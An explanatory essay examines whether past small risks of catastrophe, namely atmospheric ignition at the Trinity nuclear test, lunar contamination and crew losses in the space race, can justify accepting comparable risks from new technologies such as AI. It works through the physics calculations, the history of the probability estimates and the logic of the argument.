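# Past small risks of catastrophe as precedents: the space race and nuclear tests in debates about technology

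## The argument from past risks that did not come true

In debates about dangerous new technologies, people often answer a warning of disaster by saying that earlier projects also risked disaster, went ahead, and did no harm. This is the precedent argument, which draws a conclusion about a present risk from the outcome of a past one. Its two usual examples are the first nuclear weapon test and the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

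On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion in the New Mexico desert, in a test named Trinity. Some of its physicists had worried about atmospheric ignition, a self-sustaining fusion reaction that would spread through the air from the explosion and end life on Earth. They could not settle the question by experiment, because ignition would have left nobody alive to observe the result. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that they relied on calculations instead and found ignition very unlikely. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* retells the story that the physicist Enrico Fermi made a mischievous bet on it. The test did not ignite the atmosphere.

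In 1969, NASA had two worries about Apollo 11, the first landing of people on the Moon. One was the safety of the crew. The other, according to the *Deccan Herald*, was back contamination, the danger that lunar microbes might survive the trip home and cause disease on Earth. NASA prepared a quarantine but then broke it. *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity*, by the journalist Richard Fisher, describes how officials had the capsule opened at sea because the astronauts were hot and uncomfortable inside. The crew came home alive, and no lunar disease appeared.

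Both stories still turn up in arguments about new technology, above all about artificial intelligence (AI), though often in the hands of critics. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats Trinity as the one striking predecessor of the choice that AI companies now face, and wants those companies to hold back. It is harder to find the argument stated in earnest by someone who wants to go ahead. No prominent author seems to have written outright that an earlier generation accepted a few per cent chance of catastrophe, so that the present one may do the same. The following is therefore a reconstruction of what such a person would have to say:

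1. A past project carried a probability *p* of catastrophe.
2. The people in charge knew this and went ahead.
3. No catastrophe followed.
4. The new project is similar, and its probability of catastrophe is close to *p*.
5. Therefore the new project may go ahead.

In the "few per cent" version, *p* is roughly 1 to 5 per cent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has described a simpler form of the same reasoning, reprinted in Curry (2013), *Fallacies of risk*: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, so people should accept Y. Hansson calls this the sheer size fallacy and thinks it is one of the most common in public discussion of risk. The precedent argument adds that the earlier risk did not end in catastrophe, and much confusion comes from what people think this proves.

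### Three conclusions from one history

The conclusion in the list is that responsible people may take a risk of this size. It rests on a decision made in 1945 or 1969 with the knowledge of the time. The outcome adds little to it, because if accepting *p* was right on the morning of the test, it would have been right even if the test had gone badly. The closest thing in print to permission for a risk of a few per cent comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. AI Impacts quotes him as putting his own limit for a chance of extinction from AI at perhaps as high as 2%. This is an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm at which someone would still go ahead. Aaronson bases it on what humanity might learn from AI and, in Häggström's account, on the hope that AI would rescue people from other dangers, rather than on precedent.

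Other people conclude from the same two stories that warnings of disaster tend to be exaggerated. Physicists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and biologists feared germs from the Moon. Neither disaster happened, so on this view the next warning deserves less weight. Someone defending this view could add the case of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a moratorium on some of these experiments because it feared they could create a new pathogen. Decades of mostly safe work followed, and AI Impacts quotes Berg saying in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks. But Berg also said that they had no data at the time and that it was sensible to be prudent. A warning can therefore overstate a risk in hindsight and still have been reasonable when it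 was given, so calling it "exaggerated" could mean either that the estimate turned out to be too high or that it was unreasonable at the time.

The argument that past risks give permission for new ones is in some tension with the argument that alarms are exaggerated. Anyone who says that an earlier generation knowingly ran a risk of *p* is treating *p* as a fair estimate, while anyone who calls the alarms overblown is treating it as too high. Someone who makes both arguments needs to say whether they mean the risk people believed in then or the estimate that is reasonable now.

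The same history also supports a demand for proof of safety. The Manhattan Project's physicists did at least do the calculations, and Arthur Compton, who led one of its laboratories, would reportedly have stopped work if the chance of catastrophe had been above about three in a million. If that is the precedent, the builders of a new project must first show that it is as safe as the physicists thought Trinity was. Jason Matheny, when he was director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited the Trinity story to urge careful risk assessment before people use powerful technologies. (He said the reassuring calculations came only after the test, which conflicts with the accounts of AI Impacts and Fisher.) Häggström likewise says that before AI developers release a model, they must show that the risk is small.

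Whether the argument permits a project depends on which past probability it uses as a premise. A probability of 2% is more than 6,000 times Compton's three in a million. A project with a 1% chance of catastrophe passes easily if the premise uses 2%, but exceeds the limit by a factor of over 3,000 if it uses Compton's figure.

### Credence and frequency

"Probability" here can mean either a frequency, which is the share of repeated trials in which an outcome occurs, or a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given what that person knows.

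An example from Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows how a person's credence in an event can differ from the event's frequency. A man looking for mislaid ammunition opens a revolver, checks it carefully and finds it empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded. Then somebody points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, and he says no. Hansson uses the story to show that people go back from full belief to doubt when the stakes rise, and thinks this quite rational. If the revolver really is empty, the frequency of shots is zero, however many times somebody pulls the trigger. The man may still give a small credence to a shot, because he may have overlooked a cartridge or somebody may have swapped the gun. This credence reflects the limits of his checking, so it is not a mistake about the revolver.

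An outcome can be physically impossible without anyone knowing that it is. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the bomb laboratory, insisted decades later that igniting the atmosphere had never been a matter of probabilities and was simply impossible. This is compatible with Compton's limit of three in a million if Bethe was describing how air behaves and Compton was describing how sure anyone could be before the test. Häggström makes a similar point about the decision to go ahead, which was made by people who did not know that ignition could not happen.

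Anyone making the precedent argument therefore usually has to specify whose estimate *p* is. Launches are repeatable, so one can count the crews lost and, given enough flights, estimate a frequency. Nobody can do this for the ignition of the atmosphere by a nuclear test. Any probability given for the end of life on Earth is someone's degree of belief, which depends on the evidence and skill that person had at the time, and a colleague may have held a different one. Hansson notes that professional risk analysts normally want probabilities to be objective frequencies or propensities rather than degrees of belief. He also points out that probabilities are almost never known with certainty outside textbook cases such as fair dice.

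### Harm, people exposed and period

Even when we know who made the estimate, "a 2% risk" has no clear meaning unless we also know the harm, who is exposed to it, and over what period.

Hansson lists five common senses of "risk", and two of them are easy to confuse in this debate. One is the probability of an unwanted event. The other, standard in professional risk analysis, is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. If the measure is deaths, a 2% chance of losing a crew of three comes to 0.06 expected deaths, while a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 160 million, more than two billion times as many.

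The harm can also slip while the number stays put. Fisher quotes an influential scientist of the Apollo years who thought it perhaps 99% sure that the mission would not bring back lunar organisms, and who found the remaining 1% too large for comfort. That 1% is a chance that organisms come back. It is no estimate of a catastrophe, which would require more steps:

P(catastrophe) = P(organisms return) × P(they escape, if they return) × P(they cause a catastrophe, if they escape)

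If each of the later steps also had a chance of one in a hundred, a figure chosen for illustration, the 1% would shrink to one in a million. The distinction matters for both precedents. In the history of spaceflight, probabilities of a few per cent appear for the loss of a crew. Estimates for the end of life on Earth are fewer and less consistent. Compton's limit for ignition was about three in a million, but Matheny passes on an account in which Fermi put the chance as high as 10%. There seems to be no calculated figure for a catastrophe from lunar microbes.

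Who bears the harm matters too. The people who would have caught a lunar disease had no say in the risk, whereas astronauts agree to fly. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, says that risks are "taken, run, or imposed" rather than simply existing, and that it makes a big difference whether somebody stakes their own life or another person's to earn a fortune. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, he grants that two such gambles may be equal in size if their expected losses are equal, but says this does not make them equally acceptable.

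The period a risk covers is the easiest of the three to forget. Häggström warns against treating 2% as an acceptable chance of extinction for each release of an AI model, because the same allowance would then apply to the next model and to every competitor's. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 82% after ten releases and a little under 50% after thirty-five. By contrast, a total risk of 2% over a century is about 0.02% a year.

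Published estimates of the danger from AI differ in how fully they specify the harm, the population affected and the period. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but gives no date. An Anthropic researcher's estimate in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* is for the death of everyone within the next ten years. The figures that AI Impacts collected are for different harms, with 10–20% for extinction from one researcher and roughly 1% for a "catastrophic AI takeover" from two others. In a survey of AI researchers, the median answer ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was framed.

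### What each premise requires

The past project carried a probability *p* only if *p* is either a frequency drawn from enough trials or a credence that a particular person held at the time. It must also be a probability of the harm now under discussion, and the calculation behind it must have been sound. Trinity is a difficult case because Compton gave one figure, Fermi reportedly gave 10%, and Bethe flatly denied the risk.

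The claim that the people in charge knew this and went ahead holds only if they knew the figure before they decided and judged the risk acceptable. If they thought the danger was zero, they accepted no risk, and their decision is no precedent for accepting one. The claim also depends on who was in charge. Fisher reports the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is no evidence that any elected representative heard about the danger of ignition.

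Nuclear tests clearly did not ignite the atmosphere, and Moon missions did not cause an outbreak of lunar disease. Whether space crews also avoided catastrophe depends on which flights one includes. A good outcome is evidence that the danger was small only if that outcome would have been noticeably less likely had the danger been large.

The argument requires the old and new projects to be similar in the respects that produce the harm. Even two bombs may differ in this way. The Los Alamos physicists' 1946 report, quoted in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, ruled out the temperatures needed to do so only for weapons not greatly exceeding those then under consideration. The argument also requires a comparable *p*, and therefore a way to estimate *p* for the new project. AI Impacts observes that AI researchers have no agreed method for doing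 so. There may not even be a single number to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds that the chance of disaster is not fixed but depends on how people build and govern the technology. On that view, any estimate of *p* has to specify the precautions taken.

Concluding "may go ahead" requires a premise that the list leaves out, that the earlier decision was right and the reasons for it also apply to the new case. In Curry's excerpts, Hansson remarks that people seldom accept a risk by itself; they accept it as part of a package with benefits and other considerations. For Compton, the package included the prospect of a Nazi victory, yet he told the writer Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

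## The Trinity test and the figure of three in a million

The fear that an atomic bomb could burn the air grew out of plans for a larger bomb. Atomic bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Light nuclei release energy by fusion, when they collide hard enough to join. In 1941, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Fermi suggested that the heat of a fission explosion could set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The physicist Edward Teller spent the next decade pursuing such a weapon. In July 1942 he met Bethe, Emil Konopinski and a few other theorists in Berkeley, California, and asked what a fission bomb would do to the air around it if it could ignite a tank of deuterium.

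In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled Teller pointing out that two nitrogen nuclei could fuse and release a lot of energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it incredibly unlikely. By his account, Teller was convinced very quickly, and so was Oppenheimer once he returned. Bethe was blunter in a 1982 interview. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) quotes him as saying that he had not believed in the possibility from the first minute. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

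Accounts of Oppenheimer's trip disagree about the date. Nautilus says he travelled from Los Alamos in July 1943. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says he took the train from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's recollection better. Compton was staying at a lake in Michigan. He was a good person to ask because he was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, and the danger depended on how fast a fireball would lose heat as radiation. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled that they both thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not burn.

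So two senior scientists on the project judged the risk differently. Bethe considered the matter settled within weeks, but Compton did not. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones.

Little of the wartime work is publicly available. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher describes secret experiments at the University of Notre Dame, where physicists used a particle accelerator to study how electrons and X-rays would carry energy out of a fireball. The results confirmed Compton's estimates of the energy loss. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein mentions a report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943, but he has seen only a reference to it. He thinks their reasoning before the test was probably similar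 to what they wrote later, but says he cannot be sure it was the same.

David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that air heated to any temperature would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, by "a reasonable factor", so science and common sense both ruled out ignition. He added that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, since matter can in principle turn into energy. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts, but he put no number on it. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier doubt to make his later certainty more convincing.

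By July 1945 the danger had become a joke. Bethe recalled that Fermi offered his bet to relieve the tension, and that a few people may have taken it. In Wellerstein's version, the bet was on whether the bomb would destroy New Mexico or the world. Bethe himself worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

James Conant, a chemist who helped to run the wartime research effort, was less composed. He had expected a quick flash, but the light seemed to last for seconds. His first thought, he recalled, was that something had gone wrong and the atmosphere had caught fire, as people had joked it might a few minutes earlier. His fright suggests that not everyone watching shared Bethe's certainty, though it has no bearing on the physics.

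### The calculation in LA-602

The fullest surviving version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Popular accounts often date it earlier. For instance, HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) says Teller and Konopinski announced their findings six months before the test. The physicists did do calculations before Trinity, but nobody can say how much of LA-602 they already had in July 1945.

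A fire spreads only if each newly heated part gives off more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared two rates and called their ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

The air could burn only if this factor fell below 1.

To estimate the energy gain, they looked at nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and whose nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. Bethe recalled that Teller first spoke of oxygen and carbon. Two colliding nitrogen nuclei can produce several things, but the report assumes they always produce a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), a more energetic outcome that releases 17.7 MeV. One MeV is a million electronvolts, while chemical burning releases only a few electronvolts per atom.

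Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three had to assume a rate, and they deliberately chose a high one. They gave the nuclei a cross section, or effective target area, of 2 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. This amounts to supposing that any two nuclei that touch will react. In reality nuclei repel each other, because they all have positive charge, and slow ones seldom touch. One version of the calculation ignores the repulsion and keeps the 2 barns at every energy. The other reduces the rate at low energies with George Gamow's formula for the chance that a particle tunnels through the electrical barrier. In both versions the energy gained per nucleus is proportional to

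N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, σ is the cross section, v is the relative speed of two nuclei, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature.

They also considered further reactions set off by the products of the first, and reactions involving hydrogen, since a bomb over the sea might throw up clouds of steam. They judged that neither would add much to the nitrogen reaction, which they had already exaggerated.

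The energy is lost mainly through electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons when they collide with them, and an electron that swerves near a nucleus gives off X-rays. The air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The electrons stay cooler than the nuclei because they radiate so quickly. To find the rate of loss, the paper calculates, for each temperature of the nuclei, how hot the electrons would be when they radiated energy as fast as they received it.

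The loss was larger than the gain at every temperature they tried. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just beyond 10 MeV the safety factor fell to about 1.6, which they called disquieting.

The factor of 1.6 makes the danger look closer than it was, because it applies to air at 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air or water next to a bomb of that time at around one million degrees. The factor is therefore for air roughly 100,000 times hotter than a real bomb would produce. It also depends on the exaggerated reaction rate. The gain is proportional to that rate, so if nitrogen nuclei fuse half as readily as the report assumes, the factor at the same temperature is 3.2.

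The heated region would also have to be large. The report estimated that alpha particles would travel about 57 metres before giving up much of their energy, so a smaller fireball would lose the energy it needed to keep burning. Heating a sphere of air with that radius to 10 MeV would take roughly a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, which yielded about 20 kilotons of TNT. By the report's estimate, at most about 1% of a bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way, which raises the requirement to a hundred million Trinity bombs. The report put the volume of such a weapon at more than 1,000 cubic metres.

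Even then, they expected a further energy loss. X-rays leaving a very large fireball would hit hot electrons, pick up energy from them and carry it off. This process, inverse Compton scattering, would become important before the burning had spread far compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

Wiescher and Langanke read the abstract's proviso about bomb size as leaving open a potential danger from much larger bombs. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes the next sentence, which states that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of the required size.

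Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less sure of their conclusion by the last page of "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs". Their argument about Compton scattering assumed that the burning would advance as a simple flat wave, and they allowed a remote possibility that it could sustain itself in a more complicated way. They also warned that even a fire that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

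The analysis contains no probability. Its safety factor is a ratio of two energy rates. Turning that ratio into a chance of disaster would require a judgement about how likely the theory was to be wrong, which the analysis does not include.

The missing measurements came in the 1950s from an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Alexander Zucker, who led the work, later said that nobody had told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 assumes, according to Wiescher and Langanke. By then there were hydrogen bombs, which released up to a thousand times as much energy as the first fission bombs, and Wiescher and Langanke write that ignition remained a concern throughout the test programme. The largest of these bombs, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons,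 some 2,500 times that of Trinity, and did not ignite the air.

### Bridgman's protest and Bethe's answer

In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific, including one under water. Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought nobody had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in new territory. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

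Wellerstein doubts that Bridgman really expected the world to end. He thinks Bridgman was more afraid that the public would find out how casually scientists had treated the danger and turn against science. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, in March 1946, but whether it changed anything about the tests is unclear. Wellerstein wonders whether the letter prompted LA-602, since the timing roughly fits. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, reassured the public in less technical terms. Wiescher quotes him as saying that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas, blow a hole in the bottom for the water to run out, or destroy gravity.

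Bethe's article came out in the same month. He asked how hot the surroundings of a real bomb would get and how fast nuclei react at that temperature, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked whether the air could burn at any temperature, however extreme.

Most of a bomb's weight, he explained, is inert material such as the firing mechanism and the neutron reflector, so the surroundings get far less hot than the explosive core. The air or water reaches around one million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there nuclear reactions are very slow. The reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take millions of years to use up the carbon in the Sun, which makes it at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. The reaction between two hydrogen nuclei is at least 10¹⁷ times too slow. Stars keep burning only because radiation takes so long to escape from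 them, whereas a small hot patch of sea would lose its heat almost at once.

Bethe also tried to answer the objection that the theory might be wrong. The nuclei near a bomb have less energy than those physicists normally study in laboratories, and he trusted extrapolation to lower energies much more than to higher ones, where he expected new phenomena. The main way the extrapolation could fail was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He allowed for the strongest one possible and still found no danger. He also pointed out that the elements in air and water are common in stars, where they would already have burnt if they reacted easily. He conceded that this evidence had a weakness, because knowledge of the temperatures inside stars came partly from theory.

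This second argument makes the case much stronger. Bethe relied on Gamow's formula to show that reactions are slow at low energies. One version of LA-602 does not use the formula and still finds that losses exceed gains, so a mistake about the formula would undermine Bethe's argument but not that version.

Bethe thought that any conceivable future bomb would also be safe, but he called a fresh and detailed check "absolutely essential" before testing any improved design. His advice was sound, since American bomb designers badly underestimated the yield of the hydrogen bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test.

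### Where "three in a million" comes from

The figure of three in a million comes from Buck's article *The bomb – the end of the world?*, published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Buck reports Compton's limit, then adds that calculation proved the figures "slightly less" and that the project continued.

The figure is thus both a threshold for stopping and, approximately, the result of a calculation. Compton may plausibly have felt he could accept a risk up to that threshold, but it is much harder to believe that a calculation gave nearly the same figure. The known calculations compare rates of energy or reaction, and give no probability that Compton could have checked against his limit. It would also be a strange coincidence if a physical calculation had come out just below the limit he had chosen.

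It is unclear how reliable Buck's account is. AI Impacts notes in her favour that Compton never disputed the article, although he lived for three more years and was still lecturing in the month before he died. His silence is weak evidence, since he may not have thought a Sunday supplement worth correcting. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood him. In Nautilus, the science writer Philip Ball observes that many of the quotations in her article match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Buck's account is still the only evidence that anyone on the project set a limit.

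The figure has also changed in retelling. In a note to his interview with Bethe, Horgan gives it as "one in three million". Press reports in 2025 repeated this version in covering the proposal for a "Compton constant", a calculated probability that people will lose control of advanced AI. Three in a million is nine times one in three million, so the slip makes Compton look nine times as cautious as he does in Buck's article.

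### Dudley, Bethe and the later calculations

The figure reached a more scientific readership in November 1975, when the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited Buck's three in a million in *The Ultimate Catastrophe*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He described a runaway reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. According to Wellerstein, Dudley mainly wanted somebody to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer.

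In his 1976 reply to Dudley, Bethe said that ignition was simply impossible. He added that he shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but that there were already plenty of good reasons to oppose it without adding a false one.

In 1946 he had also concluded that there was no danger, but he had expressed himself more carefully. He spoke of "enormous margins", explained how far he trusted the theory and asked for new checks before new bombs. Thirty years of measurements and much larger explosions had since given him better grounds for the word "impossible". His 1991 statement that he had been completely certain at Trinity may well be accurate, but he was an old man recalling his confidence 46 years later. The 1946 article is the better guide to what he could have shown other people at the time.

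Dudley did get his computer calculation. In December 1975 Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, wrote to the government that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction. The laboratory had simulated the explosion of a 375-megaton bomb with a higher yield for its weight than the laboratory's scientists thought possible. The surrounding air lost heat through radiation, and the nuclear reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's original energy. For the sea, the scientists assumed more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily.

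Dudley accepted some of the criticism but argued that ordinary hydrogen in the ocean might still burn. The *Bulletin*'s editor, Bernard Feld, closed the correspondence, explaining that another reply from Bethe might start a chain reaction that the magazine could not contain. He also pointed out that ordinary hydrogen needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun to burn.

Weaver and Wood (1979), two Livermore scientists, asked in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* what conditions would let a nuclear detonation spread through a planet's atmosphere or oceans. They concluded that Earth's could not sustain one "under any circumstances". An ocean could sustain one if it held twenty times as much deuterium as Earth's, about one part in 300 instead of one in 6,000, and a 20-million-megaton bomb exploded in it. That is 400,000 times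 the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. Wellerstein gives the energy of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs as about 120 million megatons, six times the yield of that hypothetical bomb.

### A danger that theory could nearly rule out

Trinity was unusual because the physicists could say exactly how the catastrophe would have to happen. They had one main reaction to consider and an energy balance to calculate, and where they lacked a measurement they could use the worst value that physics allowed. They did not need a record of earlier tests, and the safe outcome in July 1945 added little to what Bethe already believed.

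Some doubt was still reasonable, because a calculation covers only what the people who make it have thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller overlooked a nuclear reaction in which the huge numbers of neutrons released by an explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction had nothing to do with ignition, but its effect was global, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Wiescher told Advanced Science News that people in the early test programme did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were pretty good.

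Nobody seems to have expressed the doubt as an estimate near 1%. The only much larger figure in circulation is 10%, which Matheny attributes to Fermi. Bethe and Wellerstein both describe Fermi's bet as a joke, and neither mentions an estimate of 10%. If the figure came from the bet, it does not reflect the probability Fermi assigned.

There is also no good example of a government giving up the bomb because of this danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a fission chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. But the German programme faded for practical reasons, chiefly because its scientists doubted they could build a bomb in time to affect the war.

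Trinity is therefore a precedent for going ahead after a worst-case calculation has almost ruled out the disaster. It does not show that responsible people once accepted a few per cent chance of ending life on Earth. Bethe thought the chance was zero, and even 1% would have been far above Compton's reported limit.

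## The space race: risks to crews and risks to the Earth

The space race posed risks to crews and to the Earth, but only the risk to crews caused harm. The people aboard several spacecraft died, and estimates of that risk within NASA at one point differed by a factor of a thousand.

### Apollo's crews

In the early 1960s, engineers asked two managers how safe the new Apollo programme had to be. Walt Williams, who directed Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, wanted the risk of an astronaut's death to be one in a million. According to *Perils of space*, the engineers politely kept straight faces. Even airline passengers were not that safe at the time, and trying to meet the target would have delayed the Moon programme by years. Robert Gilruth, director of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, suggested "three nines" instead, a 999 in 1,000 chance of survival,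 and the programme adopted it.

That was a design target, and early calculations of the actual risk came out nowhere near it. Harry Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, quotes an estimate that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely, even if every system worked as well as any before it. With crews of three, that is ten crews lost for each one saved. NASA also tried probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail, estimate the probability of each and combine them. This gave Apollo a less than 5% chance of success. (The two figures measure different things, since a mission can fail to reach the Moon and still bring its crew home.)

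NASA's administrator thought such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. The head of reliability and safety on Apollo decided that careful design reduced risk and that statistics counted for nothing. NASA kept studying hazards, and Rice describes in *Apollo Experience Report* how the agency put its safety work under a single office after a fatal fire in 1967 and began formal, documented hazard analysis. But an engineer can list hundreds of hazards and deal with each one without calculating the chance of losing the crew.

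The pessimistic estimates were badly wrong about the missions that flew. All eleven Apollo crews that went into space between 1968 and 1972 came home. If only one crew in eleven could have been expected to return, the chance of all eleven returning would have been less than one in 200 billion. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in a history of risk assessment at NASA, blame some of the overestimates on conservative inputs. Jones thinks the missions went better than estimated because fear drove everyone on the programme to take extraordinary care. Both explanations could be right, since an estimate no longer applies once engineers have rebuilt the spacecraft in response to it.

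The Apollo program's first deaths happened on the ground in January 1967, when a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed all three astronauts during a countdown rehearsal. The capsule contained pure oxygen and plenty of flammable material close to possible ignition sources. NASA's review board found that nobody had identified the hazard, so no risk estimate could have included it.

Apollo 13 was a near miss that avoided disaster partly by luck. During a test before the flight, too high a voltage fused the thermostat switches in an oxygen tank. The tank later overheated, which damaged the insulation on its wiring. On the way to the Moon, a short circuit started a fire and the tank exploded. The crew took refuge in the lunar module and barely got home. The Soviet programme was less lucky in flight, losing Vladimir Komarov on Soyuz 1 in 1967 and three cosmonauts on Soyuz 11 in 1971.

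NASA's inspector general now puts the risk to an Apollo crew at 1 in 10, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). At that risk, the chance that all nine crews that flew to the Moon would survive was about 39%. The absence of crew deaths in space during Apollo is therefore consistent with both the target risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 10.

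The same article gives the limit for Artemis, the programme meant to return Americans to the Moon. For the first two landings, the threshold for losing the crew is around 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip. NASA set these thresholds, of about 3%, in advance, and it has no means of rescuing a crew stranded on the surface. This is much better evidence than anything from Trinity that responsible people will accept a few per cent chance of a terrible outcome, in this case the death of a handful of astronauts.

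### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, often enough for its losses to give a rough frequency. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up while re-entering the atmosphere in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1.5%.

NASA's managers had believed the risk was far lower. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger. He wrote in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

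Feynman preferred to estimate the risk from the record of other rockets. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. That included the early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature ones. With special care, NASA might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, which doubled the risk.

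NASA officials objected that the count came from uncrewed rockets. They argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. Management again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman himself concluded that the Shuttle's chance of failure was "of the order of a percent", and added that it was difficult to be more accurate.

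NASA had commissioned some probability estimates before the accident, mainly because of a danger to people on the ground. The Shuttle was to launch Galileo, a probe carrying plutonium, which an explosion might have scattered. Jones recounts that the first study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 in the record of solid-fuel boosters. NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study disregarded the failure data it had gathered, apparently because the sponsor wanted it to.

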